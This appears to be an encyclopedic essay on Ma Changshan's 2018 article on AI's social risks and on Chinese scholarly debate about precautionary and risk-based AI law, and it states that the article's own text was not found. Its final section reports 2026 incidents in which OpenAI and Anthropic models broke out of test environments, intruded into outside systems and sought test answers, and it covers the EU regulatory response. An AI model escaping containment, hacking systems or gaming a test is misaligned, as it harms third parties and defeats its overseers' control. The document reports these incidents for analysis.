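# Ma Changshan's 2018 article on the social risks of artificial intelligence and their legal regulation

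## Ma Changshan and China's debate on AI law in 2017 and 2018

*人工智能的社会风险及其法律规制* (The Social Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Legal Regulation) is an article by the Chinese legal theorist Ma Changshan. It appeared in 2018 in 法律科学 (Science of Law), the journal of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. Ma describes the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do to society and argues for legal regulation before harm occurs and in proportion to the risk.

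Ma came to AI law from general legal theory, where he had written about civil society and the rule of law. In 2018 he was a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. That year he also published *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018), or "Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet", in the fourth issue of 法学研究 (Chinese Journal of Law). It covers the effect of digital technology on law as a whole, a wider subject than that of his article on AI risk, and discusses risk only in its last two pages. Those pages are relevant here because Ma takes positions on prevention in them that do not fit easily with the rest of the essay.

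### The vocabulary of risk regulation

"Legal regulation" in Ma's title translates 法律规制, the use of legal rules and institutions to steer or limit an activity. The term is broader than "restriction". Zhang Shouwen (2019), in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* (The Regulation of the AI Industry by Economic Law), uses it for tax breaks and state funding as well as bans.

A social risk is possible harm from a technology to groups, institutions or social order, beyond the harm to one user. If a shop's camera system leaks a customer's face, that customer suffers. If shops, banks and taxis all run without staff, a whole class of workers loses out, and Zhang Shouwen points out that this also changes how a society distributes income. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a report on AI ethics by the Chinese research institute 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, makes a similar distinction, listing "social" risk separately from direct infringement of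 individual rights. In practice the two overlap, since one person's privacy complaint becomes a social matter once a system repeats the breach for millions. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation, describes privacy as a public worry alongside algorithmic discrimination, unclear liability and lost jobs. The concept of social risk draws on risk society theory, which holds that modern societies produce their own dangers. Zheng Fei (2024), in *论人工智能法体系化的理论基础* (On the Theoretical Basis for Systematising AI Law), counts this theory among the three foundations of AI law, with theories of human–machine relations and of regulation.

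Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify legal action before the harm is scientifically certain. An article published by Caixin (2025) suggests using the principle to think about which AI systems to allow at all. It identifies lethal autonomous weapons, which choose their own human targets, as a case where the moral question is clear enough for a firm decision. Legislators applying the principle need not wait for accident statistics before restricting these weapons.

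Under risk-based regulation, duties grow stricter with the assessed risk of an activity. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which came six years after Ma's article. *人工智能风险的法律规制* (The Legal Regulation of AI Risks) lists the Act's four levels as prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. A spam filter is minimal risk, and a system that sorts job applicants is high risk. This approach is harder to combine with the precautionary principle than it first appears, because grading duties by risk requires assessing that risk, and precaution is for cases where nobody can yet do so with confidence.

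Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs and ex post rules apply after it. For a self-driving car, a safety test before the car may use public roads is ex ante, and the manufacturer's liability after a crash is ex post. Conventional law relies mainly on ex post rules, and Huang, in *The Transformation of AI Governance Paradigm from a Risk Regulation Perspective*, regards this reliance as its main limitation in dealing with AI. Ma Zhiguo and Xu Jikuan (2018), in *人工智能发展的潜在风险及法律防控监管* (Potential Risks of AI Development and Their Legal Prevention and Supervision), wanted prevention beforehand, control during use and supervision afterwards, because AI might do irreversible damage, which compensation cannot undo. Ex ante rules are not always precautionary, though, since some, such as driving tests, address dangers that are already well known.

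### Why Chinese jurists turned to AI

In May 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion of the board game Go. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018) mention the match in the opening paragraph of *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* (Safety Risks of AI Applications and Their Legal Control) and report that people were calling 2017 "year one" of AI. In *中国审批:人工智能让司法更加公正高效*, an essay on AI in the courts, Cui Yadong (2017) considered AI the most popular technology term of the year and credited AlphaGo with making it famous. Cui was president of the Shanghai High People's Court, and the Shanghai courts were already introducing AI into their procedures, so lawyers were encountering it at work as well as in the news.

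Government policy on AI began earlier. According to Zhang Shouwen, the State Council, China's cabinet, first proposed cultivating an AI industry in its 2015 "Internet Plus" guidance. The goal entered the five-year plan in 2016, and AI entered the government's annual work report in 2017. In July of that year, the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

The Plan is an industrial strategy, but the State Council acknowledged in it that AI was a disruptive technology with wide effects. It said AI might change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It also expected AI to affect economic security and social stability, and it wanted to support development while regulating AI reasonably and preventing risk as far as possible. The State Council came close to inviting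 legal scholars to take up the subject, since it had listed law among the things AI would unsettle.

National research funding also covered the legal regulation of AI, which was topic 16 in the guide to legal research projects, *2018年度国家法治与法学理论研究项目课题指南目录* (2018). On 31 October 2018, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping described it as a strategic technology. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* treats the session as a sign of how broadly the government viewed the matter.

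Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Research), saw explosive growth in criminal-law writing on AI from 2017 and suspected that the Plan's signal had contributed to it. The Plan may explain some of the scholarship but is unlikely to explain all of it. Wu Handong's article *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* (Institutional Arrangements and Legal Regulation in the Age of AI) appeared in the fifth issue of 法律科学 for 2017, within months of the Plan. Law journals seldom publish that quickly, so some of the interest probably predated the Plan.

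Wu's article is the closest predecessor of Ma's. Both appeared in the same journal with "legal regulation" in their titles. Zhang Shouwen summarizes the risks Wu identified as those to life and health, dignity and privacy, and safety and freedom. These are mostly interests that an individual can hold, whereas Ma's title, a year later, emphasized risks to society. In his essay on legal change, Ma quotes Wu's call for social norms under which AI can develop in a healthy and orderly way. He also quotes Wu's statement of the orthodox doctrine that anything without mind and will is a thing, which can be an object of rights but never hold them. Ma thought this doctrine was beginning to weaken.

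Zhang Min and Li Qian disagreed. They insisted that AI is a tool and must remain a legal object, and proposed sorting its uses into free, restricted and prohibited ones. Liu Xianquan, a criminal lawyer at Ma's university, placed the present between a "yesterday" of ordinary robots and a "tomorrow" of strong AI in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, a Japanese translation of an article on how criminal liability changes in the AI age.

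Yu Chengfeng (2018) made a more radical argument in *法律的“死亡”* (The "Death" of Law). Yu holds that law's core function is to keep expectations stable, so that people can go on expecting others to honour contracts even after somebody breaks one. Law does this by not revising those expectations in response to the breach. A machine-learning system instead adjusts to whatever it observes, so if algorithms take over the work of law, law's distinctive function disappears.

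Liu Yanhong rejected such claims, arguing that AI posed no challenge to the basic doctrines of law, only the familiar task of applying existing knowledge to new settings. Liu also considered much of the new literature an academic bubble, created by attaching "AI" to any legal topic at hand. Ma, by contrast, described the information revolution as a "legal revolution" that would affect theory, rules and courts.

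### Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet

Ma uses "intelligent internet" to mean a network through which smart devices, people and cloud services collect, analyse and use information. He identifies three features of the age it has opened. First, people now live in physical and virtual spaces at once, and each space shapes the other. Second, they live and work alongside machines that learn, so the old relation of person to tool no longer describes how people relate to machines. Third, algorithms that process data increasingly organise the economy and social order.

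Ma thinks industrial-age law is poorly suited to all this, and his best evidence comes from online platforms and a criminal case. Taobao, JD.com and Tencent handle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year. They also write rules and punish those who break them, which gives these private companies something close to legislative, executive and judicial power. In the Kuaibo case, which concerned a video service that carried pornography, the courts distinguished peer-to-peer sharing from peer-to-peer caching but did not assess the two separately or consider whether the sharing technology was neutral.

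Ma expects three parts of law to change, beginning with its values. He adds data justice, code justice and algorithmic justice to older ideas of justice. Data justice concerns who may hold and use the data everyone produces, which only a few now control. Code justice starts from the American jurist Lawrence Lessig's maxim that "code is law", since programmers decide how much privacy or anonymity a system allows. Ma cites Colorado, where contract programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the public benefits system between 2004 and 2007, and thousands of people received wrong decisions. Algorithmic justice concerns bias and opacity, as when a ride-hailing app charges big spenders more. Ma proposes transparency and audits to address these problems.

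The evidence in this part is uneven. Much of it comes from popular books in translation. Ma takes from them the claim that face recognition works better on non-white people than on white people, but most later testing contradicts it.

Ma then turns to legal relations. New rights, such as the right to be forgotten, are emerging faster than legal doctrine can absorb them. Responsibility is also spread across more parties. After a self-driving car crashes, the victim may sue the manufacturer, the software developer, the programmers and the owner, and in the end nobody may be liable. Ma also sees the two-sided relationship between state and citizen becoming a contest among public power, the private power of platforms and private rights, in which any two may align against the third. His boldest prediction is that intelligent robots will inevitably become legal subjects. He bases this on expected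 leaps in machine autonomy and the growing role of robots in commerce and culture, so it is more a technological forecast than a legal argument.

The third change, in legal conduct, has the most bearing on risk. Courts commonly ask whether a person knew or should have known the consequences of an act. Ma argues that this test assumes people can foresee outcomes from experience, while a self-learning machine may do things that even its programmers cannot understand. If he is right, liability after the event is less effective for the most capable machines, which strengthens the case for setting rules beforehand.

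Yet Ma recommends a different general policy. He wants one body of law for online and offline life, legal rules written into software, and more AI in courts and enforcement, though he doubts that algorithms can give judgment. He would leave detailed rules largely to platforms and other private bodies. He thinks state law should guide and coordinate, and punish wrongdoing afterwards rather than try to prevent it. This approach fits his work as a scholar of civil society, and he defends it as more democratic, flexible and open to innovation.

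The risk controls follow one page later, under three aims:

- To limit the bad effects of new technology, Ma asks for policies that anticipate threats to national security, privacy and financial stability, losses from wrong algorithmic decisions, and a widening digital divide.
- Against the danger that people lose control of their own creations, he proposes standards for robot design and a prior review of robots' programs to keep out malicious code. In some important high-risk fields the law might step in early, before anyone has suffered harm.
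- To protect human values from a culture of measurement, he wants rules on data use, algorithm audits and a clear allocation of rights and liability.

Ma argues against ex ante rules but also asks for prior review, which is one. The two positions are compatible if the law relies on punishment afterwards by default and on prevention only for high-risk uses, which would be a simple form of risk-based regulation. Ma does not spell this out, and he gives no test for telling a high-risk field from a harmless one. His own example of peer-to-peer lending shows why a legislator in 2018 would have needed such a test. He describes it as illegal offline but welcome online as a new form of finance. A wave of platform failures followed, and by the end of 2020 Chinese regulators had closed the whole sector.

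## The risks the article identifies and the law it proposes

A search found neither the text nor an abstract of Ma's article on social risks, so its categories of risk and its remedies remain unconfirmed. The risks and remedies below come from the nearest evidence, Ma's essay on legal change from the same year, in which he describes harms from AI and explains why he thinks existing law handles them badly. The article may divide the subject differently.

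### Harms in the essay on legal change

Ma names four things that will deepen social division: the digital divide (数字鸿沟), data monopoly (数据垄断), algorithmic bias (算法偏见) and the algorithmic black box (算法黑箱). This is the closest he comes to listing the social risks. Gaps in liability belong on the same list, but he discusses them elsewhere in the essay.

The digital divide and data monopoly have a common cause. People produce data with almost everything they do online, but they can neither understand nor influence the systems that collect it. Companies and government bodies run those systems and decide how to use the results. Ma thinks existing law is of little help because it does not settle who owns data. Chinese courts had mostly handled data disputes as unfair competition or as breaches of trade secrets. His examples are disputes between large companies, such as Huawei and Tencent, and it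 is unclear what ordinary users gain when either side wins. He points out that even the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, had to supplement traditional rights with new ones, such as the rights to delete one's data, move it to another service and refuse automated decisions.

Algorithmic bias begins with human choices. People clean the data, decide what to measure and weigh one correlation against another, and two analysts with the same data may recommend different actions. Programmers also write their own aims, or their employers', into software. Customers can't negotiate any of this and can only accept or refuse the service. Ma mentions American police software for predicting crime, whose designers gave some factors the wrong weight. He also borrows a hypothetical in which Google Maps directs people to wherever advertisers want them.

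A black box makes bias harder to notice, because users see only the answer and assume it is objective. Officials who rely on such a system may not know whether their decisions are correct or their policies fair. Ma is especially worried about public services, where he thinks programmers have too much power over decisions and nobody reviews their work. People who depend on a public benefit also cannot switch to another provider.

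The liability problem arises when people and machines act together. Ma asks whether a trade made by a stock-picking robot expresses the user's intention or only the algorithm's. He asks the same about criminals who trained a machine-learning system to read the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots, and then stole information. The second case is easier than he suggests, since the criminals chose the target and trained the system for the purpose. Self-driving cars are a better example, because a car may hand control back to a human in an emergency. Ma cites a report that researchers increasingly doubt the handover problem can be solved.

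Ma also quotes the civil lawyer Wang Liming, who observed that a product can be traced to its factory while a program may have no identifiable author. Yet Ma accepts in the same discussion that errors can in principle be traced to the people who made the design decisions. If both points are true, the problem is largely one of proving who was responsible. A legislator could solve much of it by making the company that sells the system liable to the victim and letting that company recover the money from its suppliers. This would not require the new theory of legal conduct that Ma asks for.

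### Putting law into the design

Ma's main remedy starts from the Kuaibo case, in which the courts punished the company for the pornography on its service. Such punishment is meant to make platforms police their own content. Ma sees this as regulating an algorithm by its results. He adopts another scholar's criticism that the method suffers from weak evidence, doubtful legitimacy and, above all, the platform's control over the technology. To do better, the law would have to reach the hidden workings of algorithms and affect how companies design them.

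He therefore wants to turn legal rules into code. Legislators would still make the rules, but programmers would build them into software that applies them automatically. The software would work like a device that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit, rather than a fine imposed after the offence.

But programmers can get the rule wrong, as they did with Colorado's benefits system. Ma adds that they may not know what fairness means in technical terms and often have no rules to guide them. He concedes that law written as code can be opaque, inaccurate, unfair and impossible to review, but he considers the trend towards it unstoppable. That is a poor answer, because these are the faults he wants the law to correct in commercial algorithms. His remedy is safe only if somebody checks the code, so transparency and audits matter more to his scheme than coding the law does.

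Ma writes in his discussion of audits that people who doubt a result should be able to examine how the algorithm produced it. When he introduces the idea, he does not say who would do the auditing, how often, or which algorithms would need it. His model for regulating automated decisions is New York, where he reports that the city council had proposed transparency, a right to an explanation and a right to a remedy for systems used by bodies such as the courts and the police. The law the council passed in December 2017 was more modest and set up a task force to make recommendations.

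He also takes up Cao Jianfeng's proposal for "technical due process"; Cao had written on discrimination by machines. Under this proposal, lawmakers would set fairness rules in advance for any automated system that affects individual rights, and designers would build fairness in from the start. The rules would also have to make the system transparent and accountable once it is running.

Among the controls at the end of the essay, design standards and prior review apply before a system is in use, audits can take place during use, and liability rules help victims after harm occurs. Ma sets no test for high risk, so a regulator could not tell from the essay whether a ride-hailing app needs a licence, an audit or nothing.

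### An example: charging regular customers more

Ma uses ride-hailing as an example of 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". A company studies what its customers have paid before and charges more to those who seem willing to pay it. Ma adds that customers who spend little are less likely to get a car.

Suppose two people request the same ride at the same moment, and the app quotes one 30 yuan and the other 36. Neither sees the other's price. The second passenger loses six yuan, which is hardly worth a lawsuit, and would struggle to show why the price was higher. Ma lists the practice among online acts whose motives, evidence and causes are hard to untangle. Both passengers also agreed to the platform's terms as a whole and could not refuse personalized pricing. The harm becomes social when the company does this to millions of people and sorts them by what they are worth to it,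 creating what Ma calls a "chain of contempt" (鄙视链).

With transparency, passengers would at least know that the price is personalised. Publishing the code might not reveal much more, since a learned pricing model may be unreadable even to its makers. An audit could avoid this problem by testing the fares themselves. Ma does not describe how an audit would work, but an auditor could request identical journeys from many accounts with different spending histories. If the fare rose with past spending while time, route and traffic stayed the same, the auditor would have evidence of personalised pricing that a single passenger lacks. The law could then require a refund or, in line with Ma's preference for rules in code, forbid the use of spending history in pricing software.

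An audit can only measure the difference in price, so somebody would still have to decide whether the practice is wrong. Few people object when cinemas charge students less, and some would call it fair for richer passengers to pay more so that poorer ones pay less. Ma's complaint is stronger because the poorer passengers in his example get worse service, but his idea of algorithmic justice includes no rule for deciding which price differences are acceptable.

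### Three other lists from 2018

The Chinese authors Zhang Min and Li Qian sorted the risks of AI differently that year, by whether they threaten humanity, society or the individual.

The threats to humanity that Zhang and Li identify are autonomous weapons and machines that escape human control. Their evidence for both is thin. They rely on a university thesis for the claim that American robot soldiers killed more than a thousand enemy fighters and mistakenly wounded or killed hundreds of civilians. They rely mainly on predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking for the loss of control.

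The threats to society are more concrete. Zhang and Li cite a McKinsey forecast that automation could take over about half of the work people do in China, and report that the big state banks were already closing counters and cutting staff. They doubt that displaced workers can retrain as fast as AI spreads, and they expect crime and unrest if unemployment becomes widespread. They also worry that people will prefer robots with feelings to human relationships, which take effort.

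Zhang and Li list injuries and the loss of privacy as risks to individuals. One of their cases is a robot called Xiaopang ("Little Fatty"), which smashed a display stand and hurt someone at a Chinese technology fair in 2016, though the organisers blamed the operator. Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Zhang and Li reasoned that nobody would be held responsible for the death, because the driver was not at fault while the car was driving itself and the system could not be liable without being a legal subject. This was too pessimistic, since Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

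The article's argument about privacy is better. The law relied on people's consent to the collection of their data, but AI can infer things they never agreed to disclose. It can also infer things about their friends and relatives, who were never asked. Asking for consent more carefully would not solve this problem.

Zhang and Li propose a more specific legal remedy than Ma does. Their law would ban some uses of AI outright, beginning with autonomous weapons, and restrict others, which would need official approval and have to meet safety standards. Companies could develop any use the law did not list. They compare this to cloning, where the law forbids cloning people but may allow the same technique for growing organs. They put machines with emotions or self-awareness in the restricted class. Other scholars wanted a complete ban on self-aware machines because they thought a machine with a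 sense of "I" would see humans as alien. Zhang and Li replied that such machines might help lonely people and autistic children.

This scheme does not fit Ma's evidence very well. Most of the restricted class consists of emotional machines that did not yet exist, and Ma does not say where self-driving cars or apps that collect large amounts of data belong. Anything left off the list needs no approval, so the products behind the best-documented harms could be exempt. The scheme fits job losses even less well, because they come from many permitted uses at once.

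Ma Zhiguo and Xu Jikuan wanted China to weigh the side effects of AI as well as its benefits. They divided their scheme into stages before, during and after use, which could be combined with Zhang and Li's classes. A restricted product, for example, might need approval before sale, monitoring in use and an investigation after an accident.

Yan Kunru and Ma Shaoqing (2018) offer a fourth list, from philosophy, in *人工智能伦理问题及其规约之径* (Ethical Problems of Artificial Intelligence and Ways to Regulate Them). They name a wider gap between rich and poor, pollution, conflicts over responsibility and the spread of risk through society. Pollution is unusual, since Zhang and Li leave it out and Ma Changshan does not include it among his causes of social division. Yan and Ma Shaoqing look first to the conduct of people who design and use intelligent machines and the professional ethics of those who work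 in AI, and then to better legislation. Professional ethics can influence an engineer before any statute exists, but it is a weak safeguard when the employer profits from the harm, as with the ride-hailing fares.

Ma Changshan's approach is most distinctive in how it treats this kind of harm. Zhang and Li worry mainly about machines that injure people, displace them or escape control. Ma shares some of these fears, but he pays far more attention to ordinary commercial software that does what its owner wants. A safety test would not catch a pricing algorithm of this kind, because it has not malfunctioned. Ma is concerned with who controls the data and the code, so he would inspect the algorithm itself, whereas Zhang and Li would license its use.

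## Whether precautionary and risk-based law suits AI

Inspecting an algorithm and licensing its use both require the law to act before anyone has proved harm, and both depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous system from a safe one. Chinese scholars have disputed each of these ideas since 2019. From 2024 they mainly criticized the European Union's AI Act, which is far more detailed than anything in Ma's essay on legal change, so some of their objections don't apply to his proposals.

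### Whether existing law is enough

Liu Yanhong argues from doctrinal legal scholarship (法教义学), which interprets and systematises existing law and applies it to new cases. A doctrinal scholar considering a new machine first asks how existing law applies to it. Liu thought many colleagues skipped that step because they confused automation with autonomy. The robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 was a conventional machine running a set routine, so the death was an ordinary industrial accident. Some authors even treated theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China had used the machines since 1987.

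Liu's harshest criticism was of legal personhood for machines. Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen in 2017, and commentators began asking whether dismantling the robot would be murder. Liu considered this a false problem because Sophia's citizenship was a publicity stunt. Liu also saw no sense in punishing a machine, since deleting its data or scrapping it is routine repair-shop work and the machine feels no pain.

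This criticism applies directly to Ma's prediction that robots will inevitably become legal subjects, but much less to his risk controls. Liu objects to rules for a subject that does not exist, but finds preventive rules understandable when they address human conduct. Ma's audits and design standards do address human conduct, since they apply to companies and programmers. Liu also concedes that algorithmic discrimination has appeared in many fields and will be much harder to remedy than ordinary unfairness, which is similar to Ma's complaint.

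The best reply is that victims can be left without a remedy even when legal doctrine is intact. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the American law professor Margot Kaminski points out that AI harms tend to be systemic and widespread, and that their causes are hard to prove in court. Some harms are still only risks when a claimant would need to sue.

Later sceptics make a more careful case about the timing and form of legislation. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (Fundamental Issues of AI Legislation), considers it too early for a unified AI law, partly because law responds to technology slowly and only to a limited extent. Zhou Hanhua (2024), in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (A Roadmap for AI Legislation in China), would amend, repeal and reinterpret existing branches of law in small, quick steps. Ma's controls could still be adopted if either argument is right, since an audit duty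 does not require a single AI statute.

### Measuring risk

Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (The Basic Path of AI Legislation), argues that risk management is not the natural choice for an AI law, because AI risks are hard to assess and classify and because managing them lets damage happen.

AI risks are hard to assess because regulators have poor information about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A new system has no accident record, and people may use one model for thousands of different jobs. Even with perfect information, risk regulation would tolerate some damage, because a regulator who manages a risk has to decide how much of it to accept. If a hiring program passes its assessment while wrongly rejecting one good applicant in a hundred, that applicant still loses the job. Kaminski adds that risk regulation involves a choice to develop and use AI. Regulators then try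 to improve the technology and seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all.

Lin would use different kinds of law for AI research and its applications. Research law would respect scientific autonomy, build ethics into laboratory work and remove institutional barriers. Application law would create new rights flexible enough to suit different settings, and regulators would experiment, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. According to Wang Yi's (2026) *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on trust as the purpose of AI law, Lin also prefers that companies register algorithms after launch. Registration beforehand can become licensing in disguise, and the registered version soon goes out of date.

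But rights do not remove the measurement problem. A rejected applicant who gains a new right still has to show that the program was unfair, and a regulator running a sandbox still has to decide which products are safe enough to try. Legislators have long graded dangers on incomplete information and corrected the grades later. Lin's criticism is a better reason to make the grades easy to revise than to abandon them.

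Ma's approach to classification is easier to criticize than the EU's because he set no test for high risk, while EU legislators at least listed the uses they consider high-risk. Critics could also accuse him of tolerating damage because he prefers to punish it afterwards.

### One scale or many settings

The AI Act bans the practices it ranks as riskiest, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems mostly have transparency duties. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, describes rules under which people must be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems. Minimal-risk systems have almost no special duties. The Act has separate provisions for large general-purpose models.

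Ding Xiaodong's *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), which appeared in the same journal as Ma's article, calls this grading unscientific and rigid. Ding sees a tension between product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, which the Act puts on one scale. The two are hard to grade together because engineers can count how often a brake fails, but there is no similar count for the unfairness of a refused loan.

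Ding's alternative is scenario-based regulation, which bases duties on the setting in which AI is used rather than on one general risk scale. For example, medical law would provide the rules for hospital software, and traffic law would provide those for driverless cars. The duties would fall on whoever applies the AI or builds it into a product. Developers of the underlying systems would mostly regulate themselves, except on national security and major public safety. Ding would treat public authorities separately from companies and leave commercial uses largely to tort law, which compensates people after they are harmed.

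Sun Xiaoxia, in *中國人工智能立法*, reads the Act almost the opposite way. Sun argues that it already sorts AI by field of use and effects on basic rights, and faults it for ignoring what a system can do. Sun's reading is closer to the text, since the high-risk list consists largely of settings such as hiring, education and border control. Ding's objection is stronger against the Act's duties, which are much the same for every high-risk system.

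A legislator could fix that and still keep the risk scale. Wang keeps the high, medium and low risk levels but varies the rules within each. A diagnostic system would need secure data and results that a patient can understand, while a sentencing system would need a fairness review and a clear record of who is responsible. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* (AI Legislation), also recommend adjusting regulation to the setting, with a fixed minimum standard of safety.

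Reliance on tort law is the weakest part of Ding's proposal. Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, an article on AI and tort liability, observes that AI may do severe damage, the responsible party often escapes litigation, and information is expensive to obtain. Ma's ride-hailing passenger, overcharged by six yuan, faces this problem. For risks to the public interest, Xu would rely mainly on administrative law, under which regulators can act without waiting for a claimant.

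Wang reports a scheme by Zhou Hui that would make lawsuits easier to win. It presumes the developer is at fault at the design stage and, once a system serves the public, relies mainly on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. That would help someone with a serious injury more than it would help the passenger.

Ma never proposed a uniform scale, so this objection applies to the EU but hardly to him. His position even resembles Ding's, except that Ma wanted audits of ordinary commercial algorithms.

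### Prevention and innovation

Zhao Jingwu (2024), in *论人工智能法的多维规制体系* (On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of AI Law), argues that preventing risk does little to promote innovation. Preventive rules make clear to developers which applications are unlawful and keep research from going in a harmful direction, but they do not supply talent or money. Market incentives can supply these, though markets also fail. Zhao therefore wants a law that combines prevention with incentives and guaranteed resources, and would call it an AI technology promotion law.

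This is an accurate description of preventive rules, which are not meant to improve technology, but it is an objection only to a statute that contains nothing else. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?), Zhang Linghan (2024) calls for a statute whose stated aim is to promote development. In *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on whether China needs an AI law to which Zhao also contributed, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues present safety and development as complementary.

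Wang goes further and explains how protective rules might help innovation. Users who fear leaks and discrimination hesitate to adopt AI services, companies spend heavily on isolating their data, and regulators who trust nobody demand approval in advance. A law that made AI trustworthy would reduce all three problems. This is plausible, but Wang does not estimate how much trust a rule creates, and a small company might pay more to comply than it gains. Critics of the AI Act say its strict grading has raised the barrier for small firms in this way.

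Zhao's objection has little force against Ma, who also wanted to leave room for innovation.

### The case for more precaution

Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance), thinks existing research is not cautious enough. Weng compares the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Small errors in an AI system can grow along a chain of automatic decisions too fast for anyone to interrupt, and finding the guilty party afterwards does not undo the damage. Trading algorithms, for example, might cause losses of a trillion dollars in a very short time.

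Legislators should therefore treat the worst case as certain to happen, however unlikely it looks. Weng turns this into several requirements:

- Developers would keep adjusting a system's safety threshold, the point beyond which people can no longer control its risks, using data from inside the system, from its surroundings and from past accidents.
- Important systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software.
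- Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and undergo a monthly audit, while the makers of robots would deposit money in proportion to the damage the robots could do.
- If one country detected an extreme risk, regulators could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide.

This answers Lin's point about measurement, because a legislator who assumes the worst does not need to know how likely it is. But the assumption does not help set priorities, and precaution also harms people if it delays a good diagnostic system. Some of the categories are also outdated. By late 2026 every leading general-purpose model could write code, so the high-risk class would include them all.

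Sun criticizes this kind of reasoning more sharply, arguing that people tend to imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, although several risks are less likely to occur jointly than any one of them alone. Weng's worst case, in which values, technology and social order all collapse, is such a joint event. Weng could reply that the risks may have a common cause. If people lost control of a very capable system, several of these harms might well follow at once. Low probability also matters less when the damage is permanent.

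Ma shares Weng's fear that people may lose control of what they make, but his remedies are much milder.

### Alternatives to a risk scale

Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui (2025), in *法律如何实现动态治理* (How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance), argue that neither government nor the market can handle AI's uncertainty alone. They say the EU's risk regulation, American industry self-regulation and Japan's soft law all rest on the assumption that one of them can. They propose using law to govern communication instead. The government would make sure that companies do not know far more about a risk than the people exposed to it, and those affected in each setting would then decide together which risks to take and share the consequences.

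This approach is attractive because it would give Ma's passengers a say in how an app sets their fares. It would be hard to carry out because millions of passengers cannot negotiate with a platform, and whoever represents them would need the technical evidence that an audit would provide.

Wang wants AI legislation to aim for trust instead of endlessly balancing safety, efficiency and innovation. Risk lowers trust, and the loss of trust increases the risk. Wang cites Ma's article on social risks to support the premise that AI magnifies the uncertainty of modern society and the spread of risk. Trust is a doubtful target for a legislator, however, because people's trust in a system may not reflect how safe it is. Wang's proposals for explanations, data protection and third-party checks would be useful even without the theory.

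Sun's approach is the most original of the three. Sun separates a system's ability to act (能) from its judgment (智) and asks whether both suit the task (事). A fluent model with poor judgment may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Since nobody can observe judgment directly, regulators would test whether a system can reason, give explanations, apply its knowledge to new fields and correct itself. Sun predicts that the AI Act will overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones. However, Sun's proposed stages of development come from a theory of how humans acquire skills, and Sun treats them only as an analogy.

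### AI agents that left their test environments

Sun's essay appeared in June 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, the models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The company explained in September that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

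The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, which leaves it unclear what happens when a supposedly contained test reaches real systems. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover testing, and that an agent's escape hardly amounts to putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that regulators would leave testing alone, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

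The Commission has asked both companies for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that one of its questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had reached no finding against either company.

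If the official is right that regulators must wait until a model escapes and does damage, a law meant to prevent harm would apply to the laboratories with the most capable models only after the harm is done. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a theory Stanciuc repeats. This would restore a duty to check the test environment beforehand, but it is hard to reconcile with the exemption unless the model is already on the market. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while Faegre Drinker says so of only one of them. If the other was already on sale in the EU, Scannell's argument is weaker for that model.

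Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption reached this far. He thinks the danger begins when the technology exists, before any public release. The exemption depends on whether a company has marketed a model, regardless of how dangerous the model is, so the gap is not evidence against grading by risk. Legislators could close it by also applying the risk grades to models still in the laboratory.

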